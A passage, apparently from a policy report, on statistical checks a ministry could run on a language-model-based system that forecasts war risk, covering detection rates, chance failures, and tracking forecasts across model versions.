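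The upper limit in the first row will detect a true risk twice the system's estimate about 75% of the time, but the lower limit will detect a true risk half the estimate only about 30% of the time. This imbalance is tolerable if a missed war does far more harm than an unnecessary mission. The lottery cases have about an 80% chance of revealing that the system's estimate of the risk without a mission is four times too low, but they would usually miss a twofold error.

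A good system can fail any one check by bad luck, and the chance that it fails at least one of the five could approach 20%. The ministry should therefore decide in advance which failures end the system's use and which only lead to a review. Developers will probably replace the underlying language model several times in five years. The count should cover every forecast the ministry received, whichever version produced it, so that a developer can't erase a bad record by releasing an update.
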